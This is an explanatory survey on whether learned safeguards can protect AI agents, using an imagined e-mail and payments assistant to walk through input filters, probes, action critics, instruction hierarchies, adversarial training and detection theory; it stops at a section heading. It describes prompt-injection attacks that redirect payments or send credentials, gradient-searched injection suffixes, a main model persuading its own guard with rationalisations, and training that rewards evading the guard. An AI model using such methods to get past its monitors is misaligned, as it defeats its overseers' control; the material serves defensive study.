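# Can neural networks reliably guard other neural networks? Learned safeguards, adversarial robustness and the oversight of AI agents

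## What learned guards are and what it means to steer a model

A learned guard is a neural network that inspects another neural network, called the main model, and can stop it. The main model answers the user or acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank account. A guard may read the main model's input before the model does, measure its internal activity, read its output, or check its actions before it takes them. Builders of AI products add guards because training the main model to behave well has not been enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give this reason for Google DeepMind's work on monitoring. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major AI laboratories have increasingly settled on spreading safeguards across the model, the application and the monitoring around them.

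A learned guard is a neural network, like the model it guards. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that an optimiser adjusted on examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that builders train and test such systems on specific cases, which gives limited assurance about all the others, and that no short patch makes them free of errors. These limits apply to the guard too, so it is not obvious how much a second network adds.

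### One request through an e-mail and payments assistant

Imagine an assistant that reads a user's e-mail and can send payments. The user asks it to pay the invoice that the plumber sent this week. Each part of this imaginary product has a published counterpart, and their order roughly follows the list of guardrails (input, model, output, action) that Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, compiles from work at NIST, the US standards institute.

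An input filter classifies the request before the main model reads it. These filters vary widely in size. Among those that *AprielGuard* (2025) surveys, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) and detects only malicious prompts, while Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion and detects unsafe content in text and images. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Developers built several of these guards by further training general language models for classification.

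The user's sentence is harmless. An attack is more likely to come from the mailbox, where someone may have sent a message telling the assistant to ignore the plumber and pay a different account. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in data it reads as if its user had given them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes filters for this case in Gmail. If every retrieved item contains malicious instructions, the product blocks the response. If only some do, it leaves those out and answers from the rest, and Google warns the user that the content carries security risks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes a softer design, in which the filter attaches a warning to suspicious text before passing it to the main model. The main model still reads the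 planted instruction, so the protection depends heavily on how it weighs the warning.

The main model then receives the request, the surviving e-mails and the builder's standing instructions, and produces a plan to open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and call the payment tool. Builders train the model to ignore commands inside data, and they surround the data with reminders to stick to the user's task. This is self-protection, which uses no separate component. Google does not treat this as sufficient in its own browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it has to read untrusted web pages.

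While the main model processes the text, a probe can read its internal states. For each token (a word or piece of a word) every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, the hidden state. Write $x_j$ for the hidden state of token $j$ at one middle layer, and $n$ for the number of tokens. The simplest probe learns a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples, and computes

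$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the probe raises a flag. The attraction is cost. The main model has computed the hidden states anyway, whereas a comparably capable language model as monitor could double the bill. The weakness of the averaging is also plain from the formula, since one malicious sentence in a very long e-mail thread hardly moves the mean. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that take the highest-scoring token instead of the average. They also tried a cascade in which the probe settles the clear cases and hands the uncertain ones to a language model. Their probes look for users who want help with cyberattacks, not for planted e-mails, but the machinery would be the same.

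Lowering the threshold $\tau$ makes a guard miss fewer bad cases but block more good ones. The miss rate is the share of bad cases the guard lets through, so if 10 of 200 malicious e-mails pass, it is 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases it blocks, so if it stops 20 of 1,000 honest invoices, it is 2%. Because bad cases are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose 10,000 e-mails arrive, 10 of them malicious, and the guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches nine of the malicious e-mails but also flags about a hundred honest ones, so about eleven in twelve warnings are false. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that operators who face so many false alarms develop alarm fatigue.

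An output filter checks the main model's draft reply. *SalamahBench* (2026) distinguishes filters that classify the complete response from filters that classify it token by token as the text appears. A token-level filter can stop an answer partway through, but it has to classify unfinished text. Some safeguards at this stage need no learning. Google, for example, doesn't render external images and redacts suspicious links, because a link can send private data to whoever controls the address.

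The last component checks actions, and it is probably the most important one for the payments assistant because payments are hard to reverse. In Chrome, Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model, approves or vetoes each action the planner proposes. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the untrusted page content, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Claude Code's action check likewise receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. With this restriction, a critic whose input is "pay 480 to account X" cannot establish that X belongs to the plumber, because the account number came from an e-mail it never received. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its own check and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection.

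Products can also ask the user to confirm an action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and gives this habit as a reason to let a classifier handle approvals. Ordinary software can also enforce permissions regardless of what any model outputs. These hard limits are a different kind of defence.

### The channels, and who stands behind them

Steering a model means using its input or training data to change what it does, against the intent of the people who deployed it. Someone can steer the assistant through any of four channels without breaking in.

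The simplest way to steer a model is through text that the user puts into its context, which is the text the main model reads before it produces its next words. The user may be the attacker, or may have pasted in a passage from an attacker's website. *PromptShield* (2025) distinguishes injections from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own refusals. An injection subverts the application's purpose and need not ask for anything forbidden. This makes injections hard for guards to catch, because a filter that looks for harmful content won't find any in a request to pay an invoice.

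Researchers worry most about attacks that arrive through tool results, such as the e-mails, web pages and files an assistant fetches while it works. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named these attacks indirect prompt injection and demonstrated them on Bing's chat assistant and other systems. The attacker doesn't need access to the product and only has to put text where the product will read it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) formalizes the attack. The user has a task $G_u$, the agent consults external content $X_e$, and the attacker controls some part of it, $M_a \subset X_e$. The attack works when text in $M_a$ directs the agent even though the attacker has no authority to do so. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference taxonomy of attacks, attributes the problem to the design of generative models,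 which combine data and instructions in one channel. The model therefore has to rely on what it has learned to tell information, such as a fetched e-mail, from the user's commands.

Guards do not automatically cover tool output. *AgentRedBench* (2026) notes that Llama Guard and three other well-known guards were trained on chat-style text, not tool output.

A third channel opens when a product splits its work among several agents. The assistant might hand the mailbox search to a second model, for example. Anthropic notes that the delegating agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. The second model may also read a planted instruction during its work and return a steered result. Claude Code therefore runs its action check both when a task is handed over and when the result comes back. Steering can also spread from one assistant or application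 to another. Greshake and colleagues described an e-mail that instructs an assistant to send similar e-mails onward, like a computer worm, and injections that one application writes into a memory it shares with others.

The immediate sender here is another model, and there may be no attacker behind it. A main model can steer its own guard by writing a plausible justification, for instance that the user implicitly approved this payment earlier. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the action check's input so that such rationalisations cannot sway the check.

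Training is the slowest channel for steering a model. An attacker who controls part of the training data can poison it to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except in circumstances the attacker chose. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system at a door that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. In the assistant, a backdoored input filter might pass any e-mail with a certain phrase in its footer. Training can also steer a model without anyone intending it. If the builders reward the main model whenever the guard raises no flag, training favours whatever the guard passes, including bad outputs it fails to catch.

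For a guard, the intent behind the steering matters less than whether something is searching for the guard's mistakes. Another agent's honest error coincides with a gap in the guard only by chance, but a determined attacker looks for gaps. A training process that rewards a model for getting past the guard in effect searches for them too, though without intent.

### Averages and chosen inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a model fail. The standard illustration, which Vassilev and colleagues repeat, is a stop sign altered so that an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. In the mailbox, an adversarial example would be a fraudulent invoice reworded until the filter scores it as safe. People are poor at anticipating these inputs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in an introduction to the subject that humans cannot always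 intuit which inputs will look meaningfully different to a model from its training data.

A test on fixed data measures something else. Let $D$ be a collection of known malicious e-mails and $g$ the guard. The test estimates

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,g(x) = \text{pass}\,],$$

the average miss rate over that collection. The attacker only needs one message $x$, from all those that would redirect the payment, for which $g(x) = \text{pass}$. The average can be tiny while such a message exists. Even without any skill the attacker does well: against a miss rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and three hundred give 95%. These figures assume that each attempt is a fresh draw and teaches the attacker nothing.

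An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses inputs after seeing how it responds, does better than that. The attacker could open an account with the same assistant, vary the wording of a message, and keep a version that works. The attacker can then send that version to everybody, and the relevant miss rate is the one for that message, which may be close to 100%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes work on language models for largely dropping this kind of test. Researchers commonly evaluate a defence on a fixed set of jailbreaks or injections that worked against some earlier model, which makes robust defence look easier than it is. The paper also recommends including human attackers in the evaluation, since people regularly invent attacks that automated search does not produce. Google tests more carefully than this. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach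 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a catalogue of discovered attacks, software that expands each into many variants, and a portion held back from training for validation. Still, each held-back variant is based on an attack already in the catalogue, so a good score shows resistance to variants of known attacks, not to new kinds. Google also employs red teams (people and programs that attack the product on purpose) to look for new kinds of attack, and Gavish does not present injection as a problem that can be permanently solved.

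Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for Gemini on datasets that all differed from the training data, and they included attacks from an automated red team. Their methods handled long inputs much better, but they report that these methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Vassilev notes that current models accept inputs so long that no organisation could test every possible string. Fixed tests still measure false alarms fairly well, because ordinary users aren't choosing their words to set off the filter. They also show whether a guard stops people who copy old attacks from the internet.

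### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI safeguards often conflate problems that need different evidence. One is whether the main model can protect itself, so that even without a guard it can read the planted instruction and still pay the plumber. Another is whether a second network can protect it, which depends on the guard's errors and on whether they occur on the same inputs as the main model's.

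Even when nobody has attacked an agent, it can do the wrong work, and someone has to be able to tell. Suppose the assistant finds two invoices from the plumber and pays the older one, which the user had already settled in cash. An injection filter would not catch this, because no message contained a malicious instruction. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: injection, overeagerness, honest mistakes, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. To judge the agent's work, an overseer, which can be a person or a model, has to know what the user wanted. Checking a single payment takes a minute, but checking a year of bookkeeping may be more than the overseer can manage unaided. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem.

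## How well models protect themselves from being steered

A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. In the payments assistant, the builder's standing instructions, the user's request and the plumber's e-mail arrive one after another, and the same weights process all of them. If the tokens are $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the model computes

$$\pi_\theta(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

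the probability of each possible next token. The architecture has no separate input for commands. Whether the model treats a sentence as an order or as material to read depends on what its weights $\theta$ have learned.

AI products use special tokens to mark where each message begins and whether it came from the builder, the user or a tool. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, assume that well-written software can stop text in an e-mail from being marked as another type of message, which seems fair. But the labels are only more input, and the model has to learn that they matter. An attacker can write text that resembles a label and hope that the model hasn't learned to tell the two apart reliably.

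Ordinary software has had this problem too. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and point out that programmers dealt with injected database commands by no longer treating user input as privileged. A payments assistant can't simply copy that fix, because the e-mail is supposed to affect what it does. The plumber's invoice contains something very like an instruction to pay a certain amount to a certain account by a certain date. The user wants the assistant to act on that and ignore the sentence below it that names another account. So even a model that could always identify where a sentence came from would have to judge whether the user had authorised the requested action.

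### Ranking instructions by source

The most direct training method ranks the sources of instructions and teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. Wallace's team at OpenAI ranked the developer's message first, the user's second and tool results last. For instructions that agree, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across the levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked one. To get realistic conflicts in web pages, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it whenever the text it planted confused the main model.

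The training therefore rewards the model for answers that resemble those it would give without the attack. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it improved robustness by up to 63% on Wallace and colleagues' main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack kept out of training. The model also refused more harmless prompts that looked like attacks. The team simplified a difficult part of the problem by treating every instruction found in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. They expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

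OpenAI's later version is more careful about what it rewards. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th source would accept, counting down from the most trusted. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

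Each source further narrows the acceptable answers, but the model ignores any source that would leave none. If the builder forbids payments above 500 and the user asks for a short reply, the model can satisfy both. If an e-mail then demands a payment of 900, no answer can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the e-mail. The definition doesn't rule out a planted request for 400, which conflicts with no stated rule. The model would have to infer from the user's request that only the plumber should be paid.

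In training, a trusted message sets a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short Python program can check. An attacking model then gets a limited number of tries against the current version of the main model, gets the program's result after each, and submits its best message. The main model answers that message several times, the program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes answers that follow the rule more likely. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that failures come from prioritizing the wrong message rather than from a lack of skill.

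A model could score well on robustness by refusing everything. The training set includes harmless requests that the attacking model has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. When the researchers left these requests out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 0.773 to 0.613, a loss that the robustness score alone would not have shown.

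Training on the full dataset raised GPT-5-Mini's average score over 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Ordinary chat quality declined slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models by hand. The shared bounty for each combination of model and task type was usually $510, and attackers could refine their messages after every failure. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). This is a large improvement, but far from the perfect score on the internal collection, where attacks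 weren't rewritten after failures. The tasks also differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

Later research has tried finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations of the top ones as more severe, on the grounds that a tool result overriding a safety policy is worse than a conflict between two low-priority sources. The extra levels make the policy more precise but don't give the model a better way to detect which level a persuasive sentence belongs to.

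### Fine-tuning on injected examples

Another approach starts from the attack itself. The builders take an ordinary task, plant an unrelated instruction in its data, and show the model one good response and one bad one. *SecAlign* (2024) turned this into preference optimisation, a method that developers otherwise use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. Let $x$ be the input with the planted instruction, $y_w$ the response to the user's task, and $y_l$ the response to the planted one. For any response $y$, write

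$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for how much more likely the training has made it, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the probe's formula, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely than the starting model to give the good response and less likely to give the bad one. Nobody has to label anything, because the builders know which instruction they planted.

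*SecAlign* claimed that this cut the success rate of the strongest injection it tested to 8% without making an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less useful. The claim about usefulness did not hold in larger tests. Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original method, applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on AgentDojo, where an assistant uses tools to complete 97 tasks such as adjusting a rent payment. The model completed 59.8% of the tasks without the defense and 6.2% with it.

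Part of the cause was that the original method always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. On the training examples, this worked as well as learning to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. In AgentDojo, however, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model responded to it with an empty message. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. Changing only this raised the completion rate from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also took the example responses from the model being trained instead of from an older one, so that it would not be trained to imitate another model's style.

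The improved version resists known attacks well. Injections on AgentDojo succeeded 14.7% of the time against the undefended 70-billion-parameter model and 1.9% of the time against the defended one. The model still seems to recognize commands in text after the training. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without obeying them, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before.

The same model did much worse on a different test. AlpacaFarm contains 208 tasks with attached data, and the attack tries to make the model print a particular word. Six standard ways of phrasing the injection, all tried on every task, succeeded on only one task (0.5%). Chen and colleagues then had a program search for extra text to append to the injection, using the model's gradients to decide which changes would help. With the same goal and tasks, this attack succeeded on 98 tasks (47.1%).

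The comparison favours the attacker. The search needs the model's weights, which a stranger writing to a commercial assistant doesn't have, and it could score up to 256,000 candidates per task. Still, the weights of many models are public, and Chen and colleagues cite attacks that search over phrasings or use reinforcement learning as further ways to beat their model. They conclude that prompt injection is not solved.

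### Adversarial training

If a model trained on fixed attacks fails against new ones, an obvious response is to keep generating new ones during training. This is adversarial training, and the aim is usually written as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta; z, a)\Big].$$

For each task $z$, an attacker looks for the injection $a$, among all allowed injections $A$, that does the most damage to the current model. The builders then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that injection, and the attacker starts again. *IH-Challenge* already trained models this way.

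*SecPO* (2026) applies the idea to the preference method. At each step, one language model proposes several injections for every task in a batch, the model in training responds to all of them, and another language model judges which injection worked best. Only that injection goes into the loss. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way takes 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, or 288 processor-hours. Chen and colleagues needed at most four processor-hours to train a model of the same size with fixed injections. The difference is only roughly seventyfold because the chips differ somewhat, but most of the extra computation evidently goes into finding attacks.

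The weak point in the formula is the maximum. Nobody can search all possible texts, so the builders replace the worst possible injection with the worst one their attacker found. The trained model therefore resists the injections that attacker can come up with. A better or more patient attacker can find others, against which the training made no difference.

This kind of training has been studied longest in image classifiers, where it is in one way easier. An attacker can follow an image model's gradient directly to the pixel changes that do the most damage, so training can approximate the worst-case attack fairly well. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, reviewed the field in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that progress on small changes to images had been very limited after more than nine thousand papers,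 and that the best results on the standard test had levelled off in the four years after 2020. He also showed a defence from a leading security conference whose 92% accuracy dropped to 5% under attack when he changed one character in the evaluation code.

Carlini allows that text may be easier to defend than images, whose continuous values give an attacker far more possible inputs. He worries more about evaluation. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he did not think anybody knew how to do that for a language model. A failed attack on a language model may mean that the model is robust or that the attacker searched badly, so the recent low figures are harder to interpret than they look.

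### Single attempts and repeated attempts

On a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and Anthropic has released newer models since. If each of the hundred attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

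$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The measured figure is lower, but that doesn't establish that adapting gained the attackers nothing, partly because 0.1% is a rounded number. If the true rate were 0.055%, a hundred independent attempts would give just over 5%, and there would be no gap to explain.

The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose only 7 scenarios in 100 can be broken, and each attempt on those has a 1.43% chance of success. The average over all scenarios is still 0.1%, but after a hundred attempts on each, the attacker has broken only about 5.3% of them, because attempts on the other 93 always fail. Uneven vulnerability always lowers the result below 9.5%, while learning from failures raises it. The two published numbers aren't enough to separate these effects, so adaptation could still have contributed to the 5 to 6%.

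Comparing the two measurements with each other is more useful, and shows that an attacker with a hundred tries succeeds about fifty times as often as one with a single try. A product that reads strangers' e-mail all day could easily face a hundred tries. The harm a successful attack would do is also hard to judge from the benchmark figure, because it depends on whether the assistant can only draft replies or can also send money.

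Even a model that resisted every injection in its tool results could still be steered through its user, because all the methods above rank the user's instructions near the top. In an authorised exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by e-mail to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent the colleague's login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs, following the user's instructions as it is trained to do. Anthropic concludes that protection inside the model will never be fully effective, and relies on restrictions outside the model for such cases.

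### Does capability bring robustness?

The problem might shrink on its own as models become more capable. A more capable model should be better at inferring what its user wants and at recognizing that a request for the contents of the mailbox doesn't belong in a plumber's invoice. Some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues ran several commercial models on the same injection benchmarks, and the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. For WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, an attack counts as successful if it diverted the agent at any point.

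| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tool use) | 20.4% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| WASP (web browsing) | 17.9% | 0% | 44.1% | 1.2% |
| SEP (answering questions about data) | 37.4% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 74.6% |

The newer models do much better on the first two benchmarks. The third, SEP, plants an unrelated request in the data and checks whether the answer contains a word showing that the model followed it. On SEP, GPT-5 does worse than its predecessor, and the two Gemini models score nearly the same. This pattern suggests that the developers trained or shielded these systems against injections in agent tasks, where the danger is greatest, since a general improvement in judging whose instructions to follow should have helped on all three benchmarks. The table can't show how much the models themselves contribute, because these are commercial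 services that may include hidden filters, and Gemini 3 Pro comes from a larger class of model than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Without such defences, more capable models can be easier to steer. Chen and colleagues compared three undefended Llama models and found that the one best at following instructions was the most vulnerable on every benchmark. Their results for two undefended Qwen models were similar. Injections on AgentDojo succeeded 3.4% of the time against a model with 4 billion parameters and 26.7% of the time against a newer one with 27 billion. The small model also completed fewer than half of its users' tasks, while the large one completed almost 90%. A weak agent is partly safe because it also fails at the attacker's task. Getting better at following instructions makes a model better at following an attacker's instructions too, so it needs separate training to follow only those from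 the right person.

The benefit of extra reasoning time is a better argument for optimism. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models think for longer before answering. Many kinds of attack, though not all, succeeded less often as thinking time grew, in a number of cases almost never, even though the models had no adversarial training for the tasks. This makes it plausible that a model can use extra computation to notice a conflict it would otherwise miss, at least when the rule it should follow is clear.

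One counterexample is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent won by leading KataGo into positions that the program badly misjudged, typically ones involving a large ring of stones, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

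*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair this flaw: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the earlier ring-shaped attack. Go should be a good place to repair such a flaw, because the rules are fixed, a program can tell who won, and these systems already learn by playing against an opponent.

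The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program, whereas someone who attacks a commercial assistant has to pay for queries and may lose the account, so the attackers' 97% success rate may not carry over to every assistant. The Go result still shows that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee robustness, even when the defenders have unusually clear feedback.

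All these attacks work through inputs, but someone with access to the running network can also change its hidden states directly, for instance by adding a list of numbers associated with a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) added concepts to Claude models this way and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reported and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the most favourable layer and strength. Most of the changes therefore went unnoticed, and a model that notices a change may still be unable to resist it.

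### Messages from other agents

When several models share a task, each has to decide how far to trust the others, and ranking instructions by source doesn't work well for this. In the original scheme of Wallace and colleagues, a model's own output ranks below the user but above a tool result. If a second model reads a mailbox and repeats a planted instruction in its report, the instruction may therefore rank higher than the e-mail it came from. According to Anthropic, a second model can shield the first by passing on structured facts instead of raw text, but it also creates a new route for injection if the first model trusts the report because it came from another model.

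*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) examines what stops attacks in such a team. The system has a planner, several workers that use tools and a shared memory, and a final model that writes the answer. At each handover, a small program called a gate compares the text with 20 typical attack phrases and blocks close matches. The attacks try to make a harmless marker appear in the final answer. After each run, the researchers recorded which could have stopped the attack first: a gate, the cloud provider's filter, or neither.

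Without the gates, none of 90 attacks through tool results and memory reached GPT-5's final answer, but Microsoft's cloud filter had stopped 54 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Llama model also had no failures, and they ran without any such filter. Hossain and colleagues call the filter's protection "borrowed safety" because it can disappear when a developer changes the model or the provider.

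They credit the remaining safe outcomes to the models, but these outcomes are weak evidence that the models refused. The category includes every safe run that neither a gate nor the provider blocked, so a run counts whether the model recognised the attack, overlooked the planted text, or had its result discarded by another model in the team. The samples are also small. Each model faced 30 cases of each type of attack, and zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

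The Llama model's results show that a model's resistance to attacks on one channel predicts little about its resistance on another. It let through none of the 90 attacks in tool results and memory, yet it followed 77% of malicious instructions in the user's message. With the gates on, that figure fell to 10%. When the researchers reworded the attacks to avoid the listed phrases, 57% succeeded with or without the gates.

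## Mathematical limits on a separate guard

A guard gains only a small advantage from having to detect attacks rather than respond to them correctly. The payments assistant has to decide what to do with a doctored invoice, while the guard only has to notice that something is wrong and block it. Researchers who defended image classifiers hoped to benefit from the same difference, and for years they published detectors that reject altered images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject at most doubles the size of the alterations a system can withstand.

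### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's detector $f$ gives each input either a label, such as "stop sign", or the answer $\bot$, which means that it rejects the input. It corresponds to a main model and its guard taken together. Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs, for instance the largest change to any pixel. For an honest input $x$ with true label $y$, the detector is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ if

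$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ whenever } \ d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker wins only if the detector accepts an altered input and mislabels it. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier $g$ that must label every input. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, $g$ first runs the detector and returns its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, $g$ searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for a point $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for $x'$. If it finds none, it guesses.

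This classifier withstands every alteration of size up to $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to some $\hat{x}$ no further away than that. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ lies well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may reach some other point $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

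$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector gives the label $y$ to every point it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so $g$ returns $y$. By the same argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier that withstands changes of $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for changes of $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. If an altered input is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the honest one, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the altered input, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the input.

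The classifier $g$ is impractical because its search would take too long. A small colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers. Trying just two values for each would mean checking $2^{3072}$ candidates, a number with 925 digits. No known shortcut is guaranteed to work, because a neural network's output is too irregular.

The construction still matters because it requires no additional training data. Tramèr points to evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy is lower on new images. A claim that a detector withstands changes of a certain size should therefore be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier withstands changes half that size.

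To apply this check to 14 published detectors, Tramèr first converted their figures into robust accuracy. A detector can fail on an image by mislabelling the unaltered version, rejecting it, or missing the attack, so its robust accuracy is at least one minus the sum of those three error rates. One CIFAR-10 detector mislabelled 5% of unaltered images, rejected another 20% of them, and missed 19% of attacks, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of managed 10% at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known, though none of their inventors had claimed such a breakthrough. The margin was usually wide, but in one case it was only 7% against 5%.

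Most of the 12 had faced only fixed attacks. The CIFAR-10 detector in the example had faced adaptive ones, but when its inventors also tested it on handwritten digits, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can replace one digit with another, so the good results probably reflect a weak attack. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors on Tramèr's list.

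Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the factor of two. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 of a pixel's range. A separately developed detector reaches 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

The result carries over to language only loosely. The theorem holds if the distance between two e-mails is measured by counting edits, but an attacker who writes to the payments assistant doesn't have to stay within a few edits of an honest invoice. Tramèr notes that even for images, the proof doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto the picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For guards on language models, his result is mainly a reason to distrust detection rates that look much better than anything the main models achieve by themselves.

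Another hopeful result about rejection needs no limit on distance. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes a defence that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others proposed in 2020. The defence considers a family of possible rules and rejects an input if two rules that fit all the training data disagree about it. If it accepts an input, every rule in the family that fits the data gives that input the same label, so the label is correct provided that the true rule belongs to the family. But large neural networks can fit the same training data and still disagree about nearly any new input, so a defence that considered all of them would probably reject almost everything.

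### When the model can compute what the filter cannot

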